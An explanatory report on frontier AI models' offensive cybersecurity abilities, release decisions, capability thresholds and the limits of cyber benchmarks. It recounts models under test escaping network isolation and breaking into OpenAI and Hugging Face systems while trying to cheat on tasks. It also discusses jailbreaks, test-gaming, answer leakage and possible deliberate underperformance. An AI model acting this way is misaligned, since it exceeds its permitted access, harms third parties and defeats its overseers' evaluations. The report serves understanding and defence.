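# Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI systems and how they affect release decisions

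## Security risks from advanced AI models and the decisions they affect

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them, and customers use them to write, program and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. In 2026 the strongest models became able to find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Mythos Preview to do this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software.

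A model's ability to find software flaws is dual use because it helps both defenders and attackers. Selling such a model to everyone gives criminals access to it, but withholding it denies software maintainers a good repair tool. The model is also worth stealing. Release decisions have therefore become security decisions, and they depend a good deal on how people and models find, exploit and fix software flaws.

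### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should prevent. In March 2026, Anthropic reported one in FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers. When a FreeBSD server received certain requests for shared files, it copied part of each message into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. Any data that didn't fit overwrote neighbouring memory, and an attacker could craft that data to take control of the machine. The flaw had been there for 17 years. It was a zero-day until FreeBSD's developers learned of it, meaning that no patch existed because they did not know about the flaw.

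Carlini and colleagues put FreeBSD's source code in a computing environment cut off from the internet, gave Mythos Preview programming tools, and asked it in a short prompt to find a vulnerability. In this set-up, the model first ranks the files by how likely each is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then take one file each, read the code, guess at a weakness, and run the program to test the guess. Another copy reviews the resulting reports and discards the trivial ones. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model returned a vulnerability and an exploit for it.

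An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. Many flaws never yield one. A hardened system, such as a current browser or operating system, has many layers of defence, and getting through them often takes an exploit chain, which combines several vulnerabilities. The FreeBSD flaw was easier to exploit because the defences that normally stop this kind of overflow did not cover the affected code. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they might have judged it unexploitable from the source code alone, so writing the exploit also helped defenders by showing that the report deserved high priority. No person helped the model after the first request. An independent security firm had got an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

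Most of this account comes from the company that makes the model. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* objects that ordinary models find the same flaw, and questions which Claude model found it first. This somewhat weakens any claim that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaw. It does less to weaken the claim about exploitation, where the models differed in how much human help they needed. If cheap models can also find such flaws, repairs are more urgent and holding back any single model provides less protection.

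People did the rest of the work. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it before publishing it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* records that the company wrote to FreeBSD on 19 March and received an acknowledgement the same day. markj's change record *rpcsec_gss* (2026) dates the repair to 24 March, and FreeBSD issued it on 26 March after a second developer had reviewed it. FreeBSD (2026) credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude" in its advisory. FreeBSD was inconsistent about whether an attacker must log in first. It wrote in one paragraph that this was unnecessary, but in the next section described the attacker as "an authenticated user". Both markj and Anthropic wrote "unauthenticated", which would make the flaw more serious. Servers whose operating system kernel had not loaded one particular security module were not vulnerable.

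A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. FreeBSD had no workaround, so administrators had to update and restart. Until they do, the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is public and has a patch but still affects machines that have not been updated. Carlini and colleagues consider N-days in some ways the more dangerous kind of flaw, because attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw and a model can help them turn the patch into an exploit faster. FreeBSD also released its patch quickly, within a week. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic (2026) had reported to open-source projects by 2 November, it knew of patches for 629. Rushing updates is also risky. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relayed accounts, partly from unnamed sources, that blamed a run of outages in November 2026 on rushed security updates.

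### Three risks and their protections

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared its model Astra for release, distinguishes the risk of malicious people using the model from the risk of the model taking unauthorised actions of its own. A third risk is theft of the model. Each risk requires different protections because the developer has to stop a customer in the first case, the model itself in the second, and an intruder in the third.

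In November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an AI-powered tool for penetration testing (attacking a system, normally with its owner's permission, to find its weak points). According to the notice, quoted in Sundance's *FBI Sends Action Alert Warning Cyber Networks of AI Enhanced Security Attacks* (2026), the tool can take an intruder from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers used it in an October break-in at the software supplier ConnectWise, which included attempts to log in to more than 2,250 customer environments. Human defenders may not be able to keep up with attacks at that pace, according to the summary of the warning in Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026). The speed is alarming, but attackers automated break-ins long before language models, so it does not measure uplift, which is how much a model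 adds to what a person could do with the tools already available.

Developers protect against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, and checking accounts. They also use classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that flag or block harmful requests and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what these safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks. Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or its protections fail. The safeguards also hinder honest users. Many defenders have run into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). One remedy is trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else.

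Checks on customers do little when there is no malicious customer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards so it could see what they could do. The models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its tests, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. Nobody had asked the models to break in, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names their attempts to cheat by finding solutions online as a main cause. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but a test of full ability runs with some of those off. Such tests have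 to rely on isolation, monitoring that can stop a model in the middle of a task, and training that keeps it within its instructions.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals a copy can run and alter it. A thief doesn't need a jailbreak, because the classifiers, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's computers, and further training can remove the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes precautions against theft. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still unreleased, the company announced stronger weight protection and encryption, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. A model is worth stealing as soon as it works, so these protections have to be in place well before anyone discusses a release date.

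The risks can also overlap. During the July incident, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company responded in part by tightening control over access to model weights.

### Who takes part

- Developers train the models, run most of the tests and decide on release.
- Government testing bodies examine models for public authorities: in the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and in the United Kingdom the AI Security Institute (AISI).
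- Security agencies, such as the FBI and the National Security Agency in the United States, investigate attacks, warn possible victims and protect government systems.
- Software maintainers look after a particular program, often as volunteers, and are the ones who can issue a patch for it.
- Outside evaluators check developers' claims independently; two of them, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident.

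### Release as a range of choices

Developers usually decide who may use a model, which abilities they get, and in what order, rather than simply whether to release it. In September 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

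Many of these decisions depend on a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which a developer must apply stated protections. OpenAI, for instance, rates cyber ability as High or Critical. To judge whether a model meets a threshold, testers first use tools, prompts and a computing budget to try to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The developer then publishes a system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Governments can also set thresholds. Under US Executive Order 14409, a covered frontier model is one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

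A security finding can change the outcome at six points:

1. Further training. After the Hugging Face incident OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks, and it held back one large run until 28 August.
2. Internal use. A developer's own staff are usually a model's first users. For Astra and similar models OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, a step it lists in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
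3. Partner access. Anthropic at first confined Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while it delayed Astra.
4. General access. Anyone may use the model, normally behind safeguards. Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of Mythos Preview's class, and released a public one less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
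5. Open weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages of increasing size, and wrote partway through that a partner's findings or malicious use could alter the plan. Neither did, and OpenAI published the weights of the largest version that November. No developer can call back copies that others have downloaded.
6. Recall. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still switch it off. Anthropic did so for all customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, which it announced in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The directive lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

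### Timeline

- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases only a small version.
- 5 November 2019: OpenAI releases the largest GPT-2 with its weights, a date recorded in Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to partners.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public.
- 12 to 30 June 2026: a US directive keeps Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.
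- July 2026: OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face's systems.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra.
- 1 September 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates Critical for cybersecurity.
- November 2026: Anthropic introduces Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI introduces GPT-6.2 Astra, their current models in December 2026.

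## Setting capability thresholds before testing

Developers should write down a capability threshold before they test a model, because once they know the score, they can find a reason to set the threshold just above it. Most large developers publish their thresholds in a framework, a policy that also states what the company will do when a model crosses one.

### From a feared harm to a test

The usual method is threat modelling, which means working out who might attack what, by which steps, and where a model would help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a guide from an association of large AI developers, recommends starting with the worst outcomes. One of its examples is NotPetya, malicious software that destroyed data at companies around the world in 2017. A developer that fears a repeat could reason like this:

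1. The attacker is a criminal gang with competent programmers but nobody who can find new flaws.
2. The target is a company whose machines have all the latest patches.
3. The hard step is getting in. The developer lists every stage of the attack, from choosing a victim to doing the damage, and marks where the gang would get stuck. With no known flaw left open, the gang needs a zero-day and a working exploit.
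4. The ability that removes the difficulty is finding and exploiting zero-days without an expert's help.

The developer can test for that ability by picking some well-defended programs, deciding how many successful attacks would indicate it, and then letting the model attack isolated copies of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls such a preset score an "indicative threshold".

The threshold depends on the attacker being considered. An expert team working for a government can already find zero-days, but might want hundreds at once. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that most frameworks focus on unskilled attackers and give little coverage to expert groups, who may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception because its highest level also covers help to "a well-resourced and expert actor".

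The developer also has to decide what to compare the model with. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021. The baseline should stay fixed because if each model were compared only with the previous year's models, each might add a little and none would ever reach the threshold.

Most developers base their thresholds on capability, as a compromise between two other measures they could use. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The risk itself is what everyone cares about, but nobody can estimate it well.

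### The thresholds in force

OpenAI still rates its models by the 2025 framework. Google DeepMind last updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and Anthropic last updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July.

| Threshold | Ability | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Stronger security during development; safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
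| OpenAI, Critical | Produces zero-day exploits for many hardened systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A recommended security level for the weights; before outside release, a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and internal approval |
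| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the current policy | No set response |

OpenAI has not changed its definitions since April 2025. It has since added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The new framework's top two cyber tiers repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, but it covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The older framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.

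Google has kept its 2025 cyber definition and raised the recommended security level to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduced a lower tier of thresholds for some other risks, but not for cyber. Google requires release safeguards for the cyber threshold only when it releases a model to outside users, whereas OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development. This gap in Google's rules is significant because the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing.

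Anthropic's thresholds changed the most. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed a "Cyber Operations" threshold for the company, which covered the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber. The company covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework written for California's law, which has its own capability tiers. Going by the policy's changelog, the cyber threshold was already gone when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners in April. No threshold in the policy required that decision, which rested on the company's judgement.

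Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes. As of January 2026 it had three: a break-in at a well-protected company, automated from start to finish; automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them; and widespread economic damage through scams. The zero-day threshold depends partly on how fast maintainers work, so testing the model alone can't determine whether it has been reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, including xAI's.

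### Reading OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model is Critical if, with tools, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity "without human intervention" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI does not say how many counts as "many". "Hardened" also has no agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum found little consensus on what counts as good security practice, and OpenAI does not say what separates hardened targets from the "reasonably hardened" ones in its High level.

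"Without human intervention" must allow some human involvement, since somebody has to choose the target and start the run. When OpenAI rated Astra in September 2026, it explained the phrase as meaning that no person was "guiding each step". This explanation is looser than the original wording, because a model that needed two hints in a week would satisfy only the explanation.

OpenAI's examples of "novel" are new zero-days and new methods of command-and-control, which is how an attacker directs machines already taken over. It singles these out on the grounds that defenders cannot predict them.

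Suppose a model, working alone, writes six exploit chains for one current browser but fails against every operating system it tries. The model would be rated High because it broke only one program, not many systems, and breaking a browser is only part of an attack. A careful developer would still check whether it failed against the operating systems because the test was too short or the tools were poor.

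Suppose a model breaks into eight of ten hardened systems, but a researcher reads its notes every evening and tells it which lead to follow. Eight is clearly many, but repeating the test without the researcher would show whether the help mattered. Until someone does that, the model could still qualify as Critical.

A harder case is a model told only to steal the payroll records from a fully patched practice network with defenders on duty. It succeeds by guessing a password, exploiting a badly set permission and moving between machines in a well-known way. None of these techniques is new. If a new combination of them counts as a novel strategy, the model is Critical. If novelty requires a new flaw or method, as OpenAI's examples suggest, the model is High. This narrower reading fits OpenAI's reasoning better, because defenders can watch for techniques they know, but it means that a model able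 to steal data from a well-defended company by itself could still be rated High.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI issued a notice about Astra before resolving such questions. In the notice, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before, from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical ability. It announced on 1 September, after further tests, that Astra met the threshold.

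Developers have reason to act when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, because tests may not settle the question. A model that fails tasks easier than the threshold is probably below it, but one that passes them all could be on either side, and finding out takes slower work by experts. Even a failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone with better tools may later get the same model to do more. OpenAI states that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

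The practice is older than Astra. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High. Its models' score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time. Anthropic did something similar for biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, partly to have the protections ready and partly to start improving them early. The need for this practice is likely to grow. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

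Acting early has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder honest users more than it ultimately intended, and defenders had to wait for a better tool. OpenAI reduced these drawbacks by releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model rated High, to vetted users three days after the August notice. OpenAI lists restricting access to trusted users among the safeguards that can make a release acceptable, so The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* goes slightly too far in concluding that the framework governs how capable a model is and not who gets to use it.

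Waiting for proof risks losses that no later decision can undo, such as stolen weights or another break-in by a model under test. A rough calculation can compare that risk with the cost of protecting now. Let *p* be the chance that the model is above the threshold, and *q* the chance that, if it is, a few more weeks without extra protection lead to severe harm. Let *L* be the cost of that harm and *C* the cost of protecting now. If the protection works, acting early is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. With made-up figures of 1% for *q*, $200 billion for *L* and $200 million for *C*, acting early is worthwhile once *p* passes 10%. Nobody knows *q* precisely, but waiting for proof means waiting until *p* is close to 100%, which is justified only if *q* is very small or *C* is very large.

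The precaution proved right for Astra, and it came 25 days before OpenAI had its answer. But one correct case is little evidence of how often such precautions would be false alarms. And if a company could never rule out any capability, it could no longer use its thresholds to distinguish between its models.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about capability thresholds is that their wording is vague, and the industry largely accepts this. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what "significant" uplift means. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, found that Google's framework gives no practical explanation of where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. When Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that such tests may miss new risks or prove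 too cautious, and that the best ones change often. This is a good reason to keep changing the tests, but a company can still publish, before each round, which tests it will use and what scores will count.

Companies also judge themselves. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer decide. The GovAI reviewer could not tell from Google's framework who can block a release.

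Astra shows why it matters to set standards before testing. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at Critical until the company has specified a Critical standard of protection. OpenAI paused only partially in August, when Astra's rating was still provisional, and declared the safeguards sufficient in September. Its two notices describe many protections, but neither sets out a general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

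California now requires frontier developers to publish a framework, and Anthropic argues that this keeps companies from quietly dropping their commitments. The US government also has its own classified threshold. These measures help, but requiring a company to publish a framework does not ensure that its thresholds are strict.

Some frameworks let a company weaken its protections if a rival releases a comparable model with fewer. The argument for this is sensible, because strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. But each company could use its rivals' weaker protections to justify weakening its own. OpenAI's clause guards against this best. It requires the company to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may take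 other public models into account, with no comparable duty to announce that it has done so.

Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. If that argument is a major reason for a decision to proceed, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, but only for models that can automate AI research, so a lead in cyber ability alone would not require a delay.

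Finally, companies can rewrite thresholds as their models approach them. OpenAI did not change its Critical definition as Astra approached and then met it, and Google tightened its security level. Anthropic's history is more troubling. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that rule with the present split between company plans and industry recommendations, six weeks before it announced a model with exceptional cyber abilities.

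The timing does not prove a motive. Anthropic gave its reasons openly, it publishes every old version, and it did restrict that model. Some revision is also unavoidable because thresholds like these are new. But a company that can change the rule at any time is not bound by it, so anyone checking a rating should start with the version that was in force when training began.

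## Measuring what a model can do

OpenAI's Critical threshold describes attacks on real, well-defended systems. Testing for such attacks directly takes days of computing and expert attention, so developers start with quicker tests that a program can score, and move to realistic ones when a model does well. Most published results come from the quicker tests and are easy to overinterpret.

### From puzzles to real targets

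Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions. Each has a planted weakness and a secret piece of text, the flag, which proves that the solver got in. The puzzles test whether a model knows the standard techniques and can use the tools, but a model attacking real software has no guarantee that there is a flaw to find. The puzzles have also become too easy for the best models. Anthropic reports in Mythos Preview's system card that the model solved all 35 puzzles it tried from Cybench, a public collection, on each of ten attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has retired its own puzzles because scores had reached the ceiling.

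CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on real open-source programs. In each task, the model gets a general description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it, which tests whether the model can navigate a large body of code. But the model learns from the description that a flaw exists, and reproducing the flaw shows only that it is real and reachable, which is much less than a working attack.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests in which the model must also develop the attack. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model receives the vulnerable code and the patch, and earns credit for 16 steps that lead up to arbitrary code execution (running any command inside the program). The scoring software replays the more advanced exploits under several random memory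 layouts, so a memorised address won't pass. ExploitGym covers almost 900 flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system), and gives no partial credit. A second model checks whether each exploit used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on ExploitGym, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw.

Both tests still hand the model a known flaw, and Cheng and colleagues ran ExploitGym with some defences switched off.

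Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The model has to break into one machine, move on to others and reach a goal such as stealing particular data. According to Anthropic, outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no earlier frontier model had done. However, the testers built these ranges with outdated software and reused passwords, and nobody was defending them. The model also failed on another range that imitated the control systems of physical equipment. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security.

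The most realistic tests use current products with no planted flaw. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has 226 such challenges in a set called FrontierCyber. A model that finds a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) cannot have memorised it. These tests are slow and expensive, and outsiders can rarely check the results because testers withhold the details until the product's maker has issued a patch.

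The Mythos Preview scores below date from April and May 2026. The others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, both published with Astra's release in September. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve competition puzzles | 100% | – | – |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw | 83% | – | – |
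| SEC-bench Pro | Find known flaws in browser engines | – | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 older V8 flaws | 21 fully exploited | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploit 20 recent V8 flaws | – | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in many programs | 157 of 898 | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with many stages | – | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Break current products | – | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

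Only the two OpenAI models' scores can be safely compared. On ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview had two hours per task, while OpenAI removed the time limit and used a slightly smaller set of 869 tasks. OpenAI also lists a score of 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1, about the same as Sol's.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra achieved code execution with all 41 flaws in ExploitBench, a perfect score. OpenAI gave it five attempts at each flaw and counted the best. Just over three months earlier, Cheng and colleagues had presented the test as hard enough to measure Mythos Preview.

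OpenAI treated the score with caution because the flaws were old and public, so Astra might have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024, and used that one to take control. It received full credit. The exploit would be just as useful to an attacker, but it only works on an out-of-date copy of V8, so it is weak evidence of what Astra could do to a patched browser.

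OpenAI then built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The new test is also harder, so the drop from 100% can't be attributed to memory alone. It counts only full code execution, apparently averaged over attempts, and includes official Chrome releases as targets. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution at all. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that a limit of 300 turns held Sol back, and that it scored 11.5% under looser limits. With that figure, Astra's score is a little over three times Sol's, rather than seven times.

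While working on this set, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. This is stronger evidence of its ability than the 39% result, because Astra could not have recalled unknown vulnerabilities from its training data.

The expert-led trials came closest to the Critical definition. OpenAI gave Astra the code and working copies of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

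Astra took 29 hours to produce an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox, the layer that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that the copy of the browser they had tested lacked some of the released version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. They gave it no suggestions for doing so, so their request barely weakens the claim that the model worked alone. The missing defences do show that a "hardened" target can easily be weaker than testers believe.

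Astra took 12 hours to write an operating system exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would first need a way to run code as an ordinary user. In its notice of 1 September, OpenAI described the exploit as a chain of several flaws, but the system card describes it as using one.

Irregular's results are less dramatic. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and found zero-days in widely used products. These ranged in seriousness from one that let an attacker run commands on a database server to one that let a phone app change or delete text messages it could already read. Astra's browser exploit worked only because the testers had switched off the sandbox. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

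The two sets of results can both be right, because the targets differed and the effort may have too. But they provide limited evidence for the Critical rating, which requires zero-day exploits for "many" hardened systems. OpenAI has described success against two. The rating is still easy to defend as a precaution, since a model that can break a current browser in under two days can probably break other hardened systems, though the published trials don't show how many.

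### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-known result for Mythos Preview comes from Firefox. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla fixed in version 148, but had managed to exploit them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned the task into a test by giving the model 50 groups of crashes and asking it to choose a promising one and write an exploit that could copy a secret file. Carlini and colleagues report that in 250 attempts, five from each group, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times.

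The gap is very large, but almost all of the 181 successful runs used the same two Firefox flaws, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, so none of these exploits would have taken over a real user's computer.

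Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five, where five means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five in ten fully patched programs.

Carlini and colleagues also report zero-days and exploits in every major browser and operating system, including a browser exploit that chained four flaws to escape the sandbox. Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it already had those documents, but not that they are correct.

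Failed attempts also help show a model's limits. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Its only successful kernel attacks started from an existing account on the machine. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not write a working exploit. In another test, it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

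### Effort, luck and sample size

A model's score can depend on how many attempts testers give it. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% success rate, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The same model can therefore have an average score of 5% and a best-of-50 score of 92%. The best-of-50 score is usually more relevant to software attacks, because an attacker can practise on a private copy of the software and needs only one working exploit. The average matters more for attacks on a live, monitored network, where failed attempts may alert the people monitoring it.

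Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands a program may misunderstand it the same way 50 times, in which case the formula overstates the risk. The formula can also understate the risk if the model keeps notes and learns from its failures.

A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, which is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 failures with no successes. If the 20 failures were all attempts on a single target and the true success rate were 14%, an attacker with 50 tries would almost certainly get in.

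The reported cost of finding a flaw should cover the whole search. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50, but they had no way of knowing in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, and it also produced several dozen other findings.

Elicitation also depends on how long the model may work. The 300-turn limit halved Sol's score on the recent V8 flaws. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's performance was still rising when it reached their limit on how much text it could process. In one version of ExploitBench, the software prompts a model to continue if it stops too early. Refusals can also be mistaken for inability. In one biology test, Astra scored 63%, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

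OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their results as lower bounds. That is right as far as effort goes, though leaked answers can push a score the other way. A report on a cyber test should state at least:

- how many attempts the model had at each task, and whether the score is the best or the average;
- the limits on time, turns and text, and whether the model reached them;
- which tools it had, and which safeguards were off;
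- which of the target's defences were on.

### Other ways that scores mislead

A test is saturated when models score close to the maximum on it. A saturated test can no longer distinguish between strong models, but it can still identify weak ones, so developers of smaller models have reason to keep using Cybench.

Answers can leak from the test itself as well as from training data. In a biology test for Astra, OpenAI did not tell the model how many of five candidate proteins were correct, but some versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs when it exploited certain known Linux flaws. Fresh problems help prevent leaks from training data. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 attacks against smart contracts (programs that hold and pay out digital money), all made public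 after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to reproduce all 12, and took $35 million in simulated funds.

Scoring software makes mistakes too. Anthropic found that its Cybench scoring had marked correct answers as wrong. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for SEC-bench Pro could not always trace a crash to its cause, which artificially limited scores, so it added a second AI agent to check. Difficulty labels can also be unreliable. Experts predicted how hard FrontierCyber's challenges would be, but Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones.

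A model that recognises a test may try to score well instead of doing the task properly. OpenAI looks for this in the model's written reasoning, so it catches only the cases where the model mentions it there. ExploitGym now keeps the model offline throughout, which makes it harder for the model to look for answers elsewhere, as OpenAI's models did in July. A model could also deliberately underperform, which would hide a dangerous ability.

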